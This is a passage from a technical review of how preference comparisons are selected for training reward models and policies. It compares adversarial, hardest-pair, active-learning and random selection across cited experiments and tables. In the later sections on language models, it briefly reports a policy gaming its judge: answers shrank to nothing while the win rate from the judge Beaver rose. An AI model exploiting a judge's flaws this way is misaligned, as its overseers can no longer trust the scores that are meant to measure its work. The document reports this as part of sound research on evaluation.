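A randomised experiment on question answering gives the clearest evidence of what happens when people target a model's weaknesses. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write questions about the opening passages of Wikipedia articles. They assigned some workers to write ordinary questions and others to try to fool a language model, BERT or ELECTRA, for a bonus of 15 cents per success. All the groups saw the same passages.

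The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions per passage from each source. These results for one of the models, RoBERTa, show the percentage of answers that matched exactly. The adversarial test uses questions that people in an earlier project wrote to fool RoBERTa, and the other three tests are ordinary datasets from different sources.

| Training questions | Adversarial test | SQuAD | TriviaQA | NewsQA |
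| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 12.8 | 66.4 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| All from workers trying to fool BERT | 21.3 | 65.4 | 43.3 | 39.5 |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 60.0 | 37.0 | 33.8 |
| Original dataset alone | 15.7 | 61.9 | 47.5 | 38.6 |
| Original plus ordinary | 16.1 | 66.6 | 48.0 | 44.2 |
| Original plus all from those workers | 24.6 | 65.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| Original plus only those that fooled BERT | 25.2 | 58.2 | 38.8 | 33.9 |

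Training on adversarial questions that fooled BERT helped on other adversarial questions and hurt on ordinary ones. The pattern was similar across models. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets. One exception was DROP, where the adversarial questions often helped. DROP is heavy on numerical reasoning, and its questions were also written to defeat a model.

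Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Training on questions from the same workers, regardless of whether the questions fooled the model, kept nearly all of the gain on the adversarial test and lost only one point on SQuAD. Adding the original dataset, which had about twice as many questions as the new set, didn't undo the harm. A model trained on the original questions plus those that fooled BERT did worse on SQuAD and TriviaQA than one trained on the original questions alone.

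The workers had changed what they asked about. In sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 began with "when" in the set written normally, 103 in the set written by adversarial workers, and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers asked for them less often, and the resulting training data contained few examples of an easy but common kind of question.

The models in this study are several generations old, and people wrote the questions instead of choosing them from a pool. Targeted data also doesn't always have this effect. Pathmanathan and Huang's corrected failures made up about 9% of the combined training set, and accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell by no more than chance could explain. Adversarial questions made up a third of Kaushik and colleagues' mixtures. The share of targeted data may matter as much as its content, though neither study varied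 that share systematically.

### What an average gain can conceal in a reward model

A more recent result shows the same trade-off in reward models. Qi and colleagues trained on the tenth of each dataset where the preferred response had the smallest lead, and the resulting gain was uneven across RewardBench's categories. These include Chat-Hard, which contains chat comparisons designed to be tricky, and Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code.

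| Training dataset | Chat-Hard, random 10% | Chat-Hard, hardest 10% | Reasoning, random 10% | Reasoning, hardest 10% | Reasoning, all data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 51.6% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 55.3% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 64.3% | 77.9% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 59.8% | 64.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 69.4% | 71.0% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 77.2% |

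Choosing the hardest pairs improved results on tricky chat comparisons for all four datasets, by almost 14 points on Skywork. On reasoning, it did worse than random choice for three of the four, by 5.7 points on RLHFlow. One possible reason is that the scoring model already separated many of the mathematics and code pairs by wide margins, so few of them were in the hardest tenth. This trade would suit a developer who wanted a reward model for chat, but someone who looked only at the total score might miss it.

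### Gaps in the gold set stay gaps

A search that starts from known mistakes finds nothing on a topic missing from the gold set, so it can narrow the data before the model has any weak groups to favour. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is about canning vegetables at home, where bad advice can cause botulism. A random gold set of 500 comparisons has a 61% chance of containing no such prompt, and a set of 3,000 has a 5% chance. If the developer adds new gold comparisons only from the results of earlier searches, later rounds are unlikely to fill the gap.

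The reward model will still score answers about canning. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, comparisons don't fully determine a reward model's scores on inputs the data doesn't cover. In the toy recipe model, for example, comparisons with d = (3, 0) never change the weight on warmth, so it keeps its initial value. A large pretrained model usually starts with sensible weights, and what it learns about botulism from other prompts may carry over. But the training data can't confirm that it does, and testing on the same gold set can't reveal the problem if it doesn't.

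In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how well reward models carry over to other preference data. They grouped six public datasets into two categories, helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others in the same category. Datasets in a category shared a broad aim but differed in their prompts, writing styles and instructions to labellers. In each case, a small model learned from the dataset's own labels and then labelled more comparisons to train a model of 8 billion parameters. They measured how far the large model improved on the small one.

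Improvement on the dataset a model was trained on did not reliably predict improvement on other datasets. One large model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on that dataset but by only 0.52 on another safety dataset. Another model, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, improved on that dataset but did worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data. Le and colleagues suspect that training shifts the model's internal representations towards features specific to the training dataset.

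The study shows that reward models can fail to transfer even when a developer uses all of a dataset, and that a held-out sample from the same source won't reveal the failure. Nobody had actively selected the training comparisons, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a selection rule. A rule that leaves out part of the source would add to the problem.

Starting from a gold set can be defended because a developer can design it. A developer who knows that canning is dangerous can cover it by adding twenty questions with twenty labels, but this protects only the topics the developer thinks of.

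### Pairs that stay hard attract more labels

If labels fix a weakness, sampling in proportion to error corrects itself. Once the error rate on code falls to 10%, the code share of new labels also falls back to 10%. The danger is errors that labels can't fix. Suppose 60% of the code comparisons are toss-ups between two equally good programs. Any reward model will disagree with half of the labels on these comparisons, which accounts for the whole 30% error rate. Meanwhile, new labels on everyday prompts halve the error rate there every round.

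| Round | Everyday error rate | Code error rate | Share of labels going to code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 30% | 57% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 30% | 73% |

By the fourth round, nearly three quarters of the budget goes to a group where it does no good.

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. They tested eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets, and the methods generally failed to beat random choice. To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer for each example and how much that confidence varied during training. On one large dataset, the model's confidence stayed low for 25–30% of examples, so it never learned them.

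These examples came in clusters, which the researchers call collective outliers, rather than as scattered labelling errors. Some questions required reading text in the picture or outside knowledge, such as what the symbol on a car's bonnet stands for. Others had several correct answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. Rules based on uncertainty picked these questions early because the models' predictions on them stayed uncertain. A rule designed for diversity also picked them because they looked unlike the examples already labelled. It kept picking them because the model never learned to represent them well.

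When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly outliers, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but developers can't copy the method, because finding the outliers required labels for the entire pool. Today's models also read text in pictures easily, so the outlier questions that require this would now be ordinary training data, though the question about the shelf would still have no single answer.

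### Difficult examples in preference training

Some comparisons in preference data also seem to be harder to learn than others. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and measured its loss on each comparison in the other. They repeated this with different splits, which gave six models and three measurements per comparison. The order in which models learned the comparisons was very consistent, even between models of different sizes and families.

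Gao and colleagues then trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Including the difficult comparisons lowered the win rate by 9.4% on UltraFeedback. Keeping only the easiest half raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. They acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses and that they tested it only with DPO.

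Their explanation is that the difficult comparisons are beyond the model's capacity. To test this, they trained Qwen models of three sizes on a smaller, cleaner dataset, adding comparisons from easiest to hardest. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with about the easiest 64% of the data and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%, as expected if larger models can learn from more difficult comparisons.

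They also argue that wrong labels aren't the main cause, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help. But reversing all of those labels could help only if more than half were wrong. If 30% were backwards, the reversal would leave 70% backwards. A more careful test reversed only the labels that a separate reward model flagged as wrong, and this raised the two AlpacaEval scores by just 0.3 and 0.9 points. However, reversing labels can't help with toss-ups, which have no right order. The harm was also greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the cleaner dataset. Capacity, bad labels and toss-ups probably all contribute.

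Qi and colleagues gained by choosing the hardest pairs, whereas Gao and colleagues keep the easy ones. Both studies rank comparisons by nearly the same quantity. Qi and colleagues rank by the preferred response's lead, and the loss that Gao and colleagues use rises as that lead shrinks.

The methods differ in which model does the ranking. Gao and colleagues use models similar to the one they will train, so a high loss means such a model can't learn the comparison from the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues use a separate model that has already had preference training, so another model may be able to learn some of the pairs that are hard for it. The two groups also keep different amounts of data. Qi and colleagues tested the rival method on a 10% budget, and on RewardBench it scored higher than random choice but lower than their own method for all four datasets. Gao and colleagues recommend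 keeping about half of UltraFeedback, and found that keeping too little limits training to the simplest examples. These results suggest that developers shouldn't treat high loss alone as a sign of a valuable comparison, but they don't settle which end of the ranking is better.

### The policy and its comparisons shrink together

When the policy generates the answers to be compared, each round of training also changes the next round's pool. In the example with four answers about rice, two answers sampled from the starting policy give different advice about half the time. After the developer corrects the score for reheating and retrains, 92% of the assistant's answers ask how long the rice sat out, and two samples give different advice only 15% of the time. A set of 1,000 labeled comparisons now includes about 145 between different pieces of advice, down from 495, and the rest are between different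 wordings of the same advice.

The reward model then learns mostly about wording, so training the policy on it does little to encourage different advice. Keeping old comparisons, which worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, helps the reward model judge answers the policy no longer gives, but not good answers it never gave.

Even when the prompts are varied, the responses can be too narrow. Melikidze and colleagues tested a method that always pairs an answer from a small Qwen model with one from a large Qwen model and assumes the large model's answer is better. A reward model trained on these pairs scored 39.0% on RewardBench 2, while one trained on random pairs from 30 models, using the same prompts, scored 56.8%. The researchers attribute the gap to the lack of diversity. A reward model can fit the Qwen pairs by recognising the large model's style, which doesn't help it judge answers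 from other sources. The method also has no judge to check which answer is better, and this may have lowered the score too, because the small model must sometimes have given the better answer.

Policies trained on the same pairs with DPO beat those trained on random pairs by an average of 9 points across four benchmarks, but the advantage largely disappeared with two other training algorithms. Narrow data can therefore work well for one use and fail for another, and a developer who judged this dataset only by the DPO policy would have missed its weaknesses.

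Hu and colleagues' results support accepting a narrow pool, since their simulated robots did worse when some labels went to older behaviour. This argument is strong when the labels are used for one policy for a short time. However, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, datasets often remain in use after the models that selected them have been replaced, and a preference dataset that suits the current policy may be a poor starting point for the next one.

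### What the remedies cost

Developers have several ways to keep coverage, and most can be combined.

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random share of the labels | Fewer labels for known weaknesses | Can miss rare groups |
| Quotas by group | Someone must define the groups and sort the pool | Protects only the groups on the list |
| Diversity term in the selection rule | Extra computation for embeddings or gradients | Can favour outliers |
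| Importance weights | Almost no computation, but noisier estimates | Needs some labels from every group |
| Untouched random test set | Labels that never enter training | Detects narrowing without preventing it |

A random share is the easiest to add. With probability ε, say 10%, the developer picks a comparison at random, and otherwise follows the selection rule. This gives every comparison some chance of selection, which importance weights also require. But it protects rare groups only weakly. If 50 of 1,000 labels are random, a group that makes up 1% of the pool has a 61% chance of getting none of those 50.

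Mixing in ordinary data has helped in some experiments but not in others. It turned a nearly useless reward model into a usable one in Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, but it didn't fix the models that Kaushik and colleagues trained on questions that fooled BERT. Gao and colleagues put some randomly chosen comparisons in every batch while training moved from easy to difficult examples, and performance dropped just as it had without them. Randomly chosen comparisons add coverage, but they don't remove bad or unlearnable comparisons from the rest of the data.

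Quotas guarantee labels for small groups. Giving everyday prompts and code 500 labels each would limit code to half the labels. However, weighting the two groups by 1.8 and 0.2 respectively to match the pool would make the 1,000 labels only about as precise as 610 random ones for estimating the pool average. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models to judge how language models use software tools, balances its training pairs by data source and by how strongly one response beats the other. Balancing by strength of preference helps with several of the problems above because it keeps near-ties and obvious mismatches from dominating the data. The method also discards pairs that are too complicated, which limits hard outliers but may exclude real difficulties.

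Diversity terms need no list of groups. The matrix V encourages diversity across gradient directions, and Zhang and colleagues' bonus for seldom-sampled clusters encourages it across topics. SHARP has no such term, although Belakaria and colleagues note that other active learning methods emphasise diversity. The diversity rule failed in Karamcheti and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that being different doesn't make an example learnable. They suggest updating the record of what the model has learned after each round, and training a classifier to recognise examples like those the model never learns. A developer could do a rougher version by hand, checking whether the last batch of code labels reduced the error on code before buying another.

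Le and colleagues' remedy changes how the reward model is trained instead of how its data is selected. It penalises the model for moving its internal representations far from those of the pretrained model, which requires keeping a frozen copy in memory. The penalty raised one model's gain over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points, and gave the best or equal best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. In one case, the trained model still did worse than its teacher on unfamiliar data. A similar penalty barely helped when Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned a reward model on corrected failures alone, so this kind of penalty seems to preserve knowledge when the training data is reasonably broad but not when it is extremely narrow.

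Of the remedies in the table, only a random test set lets the developer check whether the others are working. The developer sets it aside before selection starts and never uses it to find mistakes or choose a checkpoint. With 500 random comparisons and a true accuracy of 88%, the estimate will usually be within about 3 points. But only about 50 of those comparisons will involve code, so the estimate for code could easily be off by 13 points.

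Importance weights are more useful for test sets than for training. Farquhar and colleagues recommend them for testing, where there is no overfitting for the selection bias to cancel. If the developer samples the 500 test comparisons in proportion to expected error, 125 will be about code, and the likely error in the estimate for code shrinks to about 8 points. With weights of 0.4 for code and 1.2 for the rest, the estimate for the whole pool is as precise as before. Neither kind of test set measures performance on prompts that the pool lacks, so a developer who expects new users also needs comparisons from a different source.

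## Whether targeted selection beats random selection

Researchers have compared selection rules with random selection since the first experiments with neural reward models, and their results depend on the task, the pool of candidates and the measure of success.

### Disagreement between reward models in robots and games

Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs of clips on which their reward models' predictions differed most, and in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They had trained each reward model on a different random resample of the labelled comparisons. To test this selection method, they repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They published the results as learning curves, without giving a number for each task.

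The timing of the labels made a clearer difference. Collecting every label at the start of training sometimes produced a Pong agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on endlessly.

Later robot experiments also gave mixed results. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used disagreement to select comparisons throughout because it had "reliably resulted in highest performing policies" when Lee and colleagues tested several selection rules. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), disagreement helped a robot arm learn some tasks, especially opening a drawer, but made no difference on others.

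The number of labels available at the start may explain some of this. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), a simulated cheetah scored 41.6 with disagreement-based selection and 34.2 with random selection when training began with 50 random labels. The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100. The paper suggests that 25 labels are too few to make the ensemble's disagreement informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without targeted selection.

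*LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from teachers with different priorities, compared choosing pairs at random with choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. Choosing uncertain pairs gave a modest gain, and random choice achieved most of the possible performance. The length of the clips mattered more than which clips the teachers saw.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) is the most careful of these robotics studies. Its method, PreferenceEKF, tracks which reward models remain plausible by updating an estimate of 200 numbers after each label, instead of retraining a whole network. Zhou and Biyik compared it with four other ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks, with 60 labels and 12 random seeds per task. The selection rule picked the comparison whose label should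 reveal the most about the parameters, as measured by I(Y; θ) from the discussion of reducible error.

The table shows this rule's gain over random choice, measured by the scaled area under the learning curve. This area is larger when a reward model predicts unseen labels well after few comparisons.

| Method | Gain over random choice | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
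| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

PreferenceEKF gained almost nothing from selection, but it beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both used the selection rule. Subtracting its small gain from that lead leaves PreferenceEKF with randomly selected labels about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen labels. Learning more from each label therefore helped more than choosing which labels to collect. The ensemble may have gained most from selection because it had the most room to improve.

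Zhou and Biyik also tried disagreement and plain uncertainty as selection rules, but only the information rule matched or beat random selection for all five methods. When they trained policies on the reward models from the active runs, the policies performed about equally well, so the differences in the table had little effect on behaviour.

### Random choice with language models

Oh and colleagues tested selection with online DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses throughout training. They first keep the prompts where the policy's sampled responses have the lowest average log-probability, a sign that the policy is unsure what to write. From those prompts, they then pick the pairs with the largest implicit margins.

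The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions with 10,000 examples for each. The judges that labelled comparisons included DeBERTa (a small and fairly weak reward model), Skywork-Reward-V2, the safety model Beaver and three sizes of GPT-5. Every run had the same labelling budget and 625 training steps, and each setting was run with three seeds.

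The measure was the policy's win rate against its own starting point. The table below shows the number of settings in which each method had the higher average.

| Judge | Random choice higher | Selection rule higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver | 0 | 3 |
| DeBERTa | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 models | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 10 |

With the strongest judges, the rule did worse than random choice every time, by 3 to 19 percentage points, though Oh and colleagues describe its benefit as negligible. When GPT-5 judged answers to general instructions, random choice raised the win rate to 54.7%, while the rule left it at 49.0%, roughly where it started.

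Win rates can be misleading. In one run with Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing within 500 steps, but its win rate rose above 70%. The researchers therefore also tracked accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

The strongest evidence for the targeted selection rule comes from harmlessness, where random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while the rule left it almost unchanged. The large variation between seeds suggests that a few collapsed runs caused these average drops.

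However, the rule did not reliably prevent collapse. On general instructions, with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed under the rule but not under random choice. With Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B collapsed under both. Across all 27 settings, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six settings with random choice and three with the rule. If each of these drops reflects about one failed run, random choice failed in about six of its 81 runs and the rule in about three of its 81, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

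The rule also took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. At $3 per GPU-hour, the extra time costs about 14 cents per cycle. Even if each cycle used only one human label, that label would cost several times more than the extra computing time.

The experiment tests only this one rule, which doesn't start from known mistakes or use gradients, and the models are fairly small. Choosing comparisons by gradient direction did beat random choice in the ActiveDPO and Fisher information experiments, though reward models supplied the labels. SHARP's gains of up to 5% were measured against ordinary DPO, and the Skywork search was never tested against an equal number of randomly chosen comparisons.

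### Large gaps in a varied pool

The strongest result in favour of targeted selection comes from Melikidze and colleagues. Their pipeline uses an ensemble of 20 small networks, which all take input from the same frozen reward model, to predict a score and an interval for each of the 30 responses to a prompt. A rule then picks two responses per prompt for labelling.

Suppose the cooking assistant's developer has three answers to a question about lentil soup, with these predictions:

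| Answer | Predicted score |
| --- | --- |
| Numbered recipe | 2.0 ± 0.5 |
| Short paragraph | 1.8 ± 0.3 |
| Rambling story | −2.0 ± 1.0 |

DeltaUCB, one of the two new rules, picks the pair of answers with the largest score gap that their intervals allow. Here it pairs the numbered recipe with the story, whose scores could differ by as much as 2.5 − (−3.0) = 5.5. The other rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random score from each interval and picks the answer with the highest score, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. Here the lowest is always the story, and the highest is the numbered recipe about 70% of the time and the short paragraph about 30%.

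Both rules mostly select comparisons whose winner the reward model can already predict, and neither targets areas where it performs poorly. Training that model on these comparisons would improve it very little. But Melikidze and colleagues use the labelled comparisons to train a separate policy and a separate reward model, and a comparison that the selecting model predicts easily may still be informative for those.

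The next table gives their main results on UltraFeedback prompts. The policy gain is an average over four benchmarks after DPO, and the reward model gain is on RewardBench 2. Both gains are in percentage points over the same base model. The score gap is the average difference between the two selected responses' scores on the judge's five-point scale.

| Selection rule | Score gap | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
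| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain winner) | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two promising responses) | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB (a strong response and its closest rival) | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Targeted selection has a large advantage for policies. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the new rules beat those trained on 60,000 random ones, and the paper bases its claim of using one-sixth of the labels on this result. The new rules beat random choice by 4.7 to 8.1 points on all four sets of prompts tested. Much of this lead comes from the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, but without it DRTS still gained 8.3 points on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 3.6 for random choice.

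Three established rules for selecting comparisons, designed to find good responses or reduce uncertainty, produced worse policies than random selection. When both responses in a comparison were excellent, the policy had little to learn from it because the losing response was nearly as good as the winning one.

The advantage for reward models is less certain. The new rules beat random choice in seven of eight comparisons, by 2.3 to 6.1 points, and lost the other by 1.2. But when the researchers repeated selection with five seeds, the average gain was 27.7 for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 from a single run of random choice. DeltaUCB's original score was more than five standard deviations above its new average, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The repeats may have used settings tuned for DPO instead of reward modelling.

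Tuning also favoured the active rules. For each rule, the researchers tried up to 12 settings of the uncertainty model and kept the one that scored best on the final benchmarks, while random choice had no such settings to tune. The policy gains persisted when the experiments were repeated, averaging 11.4 and 10.1 points.

The size of the benefit also depends on the training algorithm. With IPO, an alternative to DPO, random choice gained 12.3 points, DeltaUCB 12.6 and DRTS 15.8. With SimPO, another alternative, the gains were 16.6, 17.5 and 18.1, and ordinary variation between training runs was about 1.5 points. Random choice with SimPO therefore beat every selection rule the researchers tested with DPO. At least with 60,000 labels, a developer using DPO might gain more by changing the algorithm than by changing the comparisons, although the new rules reached their best performance with far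 fewer labels.

### Near-ties against large gaps

Zhao and Jun's rule would choose a different pair of soup answers, the near-tie between the numbered recipe and the short paragraph. The rule adds the two answers' uncertainties, subtracts the size of the margin, and picks the pair with the most remaining uncertainty. The result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the numbered recipe and the short paragraph, and 1.5 − 4.0 = −2.5 for the numbered recipe and the story.

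One test of the rule used Anthropic's preference data and a linear reward model trained on frozen embeddings. Across 50 runs, models trained on the comparisons the rule selected consistently ranked more unseen comparisons correctly than models trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other rules. With D-optimality, accuracy rose quickly but then stalled, while with selection by smallest estimated margin, it rose slowly at first and later caught up.

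Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models gave higher average scores to the responses chosen with their method, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This tests whether better rankings lead to better answers, but Zhao and Jun did not train a policy.

Selecting near-ties can also work badly. In an artificial test, the researchers made 60 easy comparisons and 40 hard ones with small margins that all depended on the same direction in the model. Picking the smallest margin concentrated the labels on that direction and left many easy comparisons uncertain. It did much worse than every other method, including random selection. A second method from the same paper, which plans labels one round at a time, did best. It is designed to make the uncertainty of every comparison, including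 the easy ones, small relative to its margin.

Different goals may partly explain why one group gained from near-ties and another from large gaps. Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order, including a prompt's second- and third-best answers. Melikidze and colleagues test selection rules for training both reward models and policies, using the same pool and judge. InfoMax, the closest of their rules to choosing near-ties, beat random choice for reward models on three of four prompt sets but lost to it for policies on all four. The difference in goals can't explain everything, though, because large gaps seemed to help reward models as well.

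Label noise gives another reason to avoid near-ties. If the true margin is 0.1, labellers prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, and a developer needs about 1,100 labels for the majority to be right with 95% probability. With a margin of 2, three labels are enough. The mistake also matters less in the first case, since a policy that writes the worse response loses only 0.1 points. (A near-tie can still be worth labelling if it teaches the model about other comparisons.)

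Zhao and Jun's theory includes this noise, but it lets the learner ask about the same comparison repeatedly, whereas a preference dataset usually has one label per comparison. The AI judge that Melikidze and colleagues used agreed with people on only 62.7% of comparisons from AlpacaEval, so its labels on close pairs may be especially unreliable. Neither paper varied the noise on its own, so it is unknown how much of the difference the noise explains.

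The most important difference between the studies may be the pools their rules selected from. Zhao and Jun had two fixed responses to each prompt, so their rule decided which prompts to label. Melikidze and colleagues labelled one pair for every prompt, and their rules decided which of 30 responses to compare. A developer could do both, by pairing a good answer with a bad one for each prompt and labelling only the pairs where the reward model's ranking is uncertain.

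Large-gap rules also need a pool that contains large gaps. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to their 15 largest language models, DRTS produced much worse policies. With only the five largest and five smallest models, it stayed competitive with using all 30. The responses in Oh and colleagues' experiments all came from one policy, so they probably differed less in quality, leaving fewer large gaps to select. Their rule also measured margins with the policy's own implicit reward, so large margins may not have reflected large differences in quality. Melikidze and colleagues instead started from a strong reward model already trained on a great many comparisons.

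None of these studies compared the two kinds of rule on the same pool. A direct test would select near-ties and large gaps from the same sets of responses, then train a reward model and a policy on each selection.

### Designing a fair test

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a protocol for testing selection by disagreement between judges. The protocol requires at least a control group of the same size, drawn at random from the same eligible prompts. It adds a second control group, matched on the spread of initial scores but chosen without regard to disagreement. If the selected comparisons outperform the random ones but not the matched ones, the benefit probably came from their difficulty, and a simpler rule would have worked. The pilot results include only the random control.

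The budget should cover all costs, including compute. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating 30 responses to each of about 60,000 prompts took 600 GPU-hours, judging them took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. Random selection can pick two models for each prompt before they generate any responses, so it needs only a fifteenth of the generation and judging. The table compares 60,000 random comparisons with 10,000 chosen ones, assuming $3 per GPU-hour and $1 per human label.

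| | 60,000 random | 10,000 chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing responses | 40 GPU-hours | 100 GPU-hours |
| Selecting pairs | 0 | 5 GPU-hours |
| Judging by AI | 40 GPU-hours | 7 GPU-hours |
| Total with an AI judge | 80 GPU-hours | 112 GPU-hours |
| Total with human labels | about $60,100 | about $10,300 |

Targeted selection costs more than random selection when an AI judge provides the labels, even though it uses only one-sixth as many. It would save nearly $50,000 with human labellers if the result carries over to human labels, which these experiments didn't test.

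Human labels could change which selection rules work best, as well as the cost. People disagree with each other, get tired, and make mistakes on different comparisons than an AI judge does. When Zhou and Biyik tried labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of their five methods predicted the preferences well, which they attribute to differences between the annotators. Christiano and colleagues used human labels in their main experiments, but used simulated labels to compare disagreement-based selection with random selection.

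Detecting small gains also takes many repeated runs. In the more stable of Oh and colleagues' settings, win rates varied by around 3 percentage points between seeds. With three seeds per method, a difference has to reach about 7 points to be clearly more than noise. Detecting a true gain of 2 points four times out of five would take about 35 runs per method. Using the same seeds and test prompts for both methods can reduce this number. Repeated runs are practical with small reward models but usually not with large language models, so a test of a large model should at least report the smallest gain it could have detected.

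The judge that scores the final policy should not be the one that supplied the labels. Otherwise, a selection rule can look good because it teaches the policy the judge's mistakes faster, as Beaver's preference for empty answers shows. People should check a sample of the final answers, and tests with verifiable answers can catch a loss of general ability. Random selection should get as much tuning as the selection rule, and the final benchmarks should not be used for tuning either one.

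Finally, the test should report accuracy on weak spots and ordinary cases separately. Suppose training on comparisons chosen for their difficulty raises the accuracy of the general assistant's reward model from 70% to 80% on code but lowers it from 90% to 88% on everyday prompts. If 10% of the pool is code, overall accuracy falls from 88% to 87.2%. Reporting only the overall figure would make the selection look like a failure, while testing only on code would miss the drop on everyday prompts.
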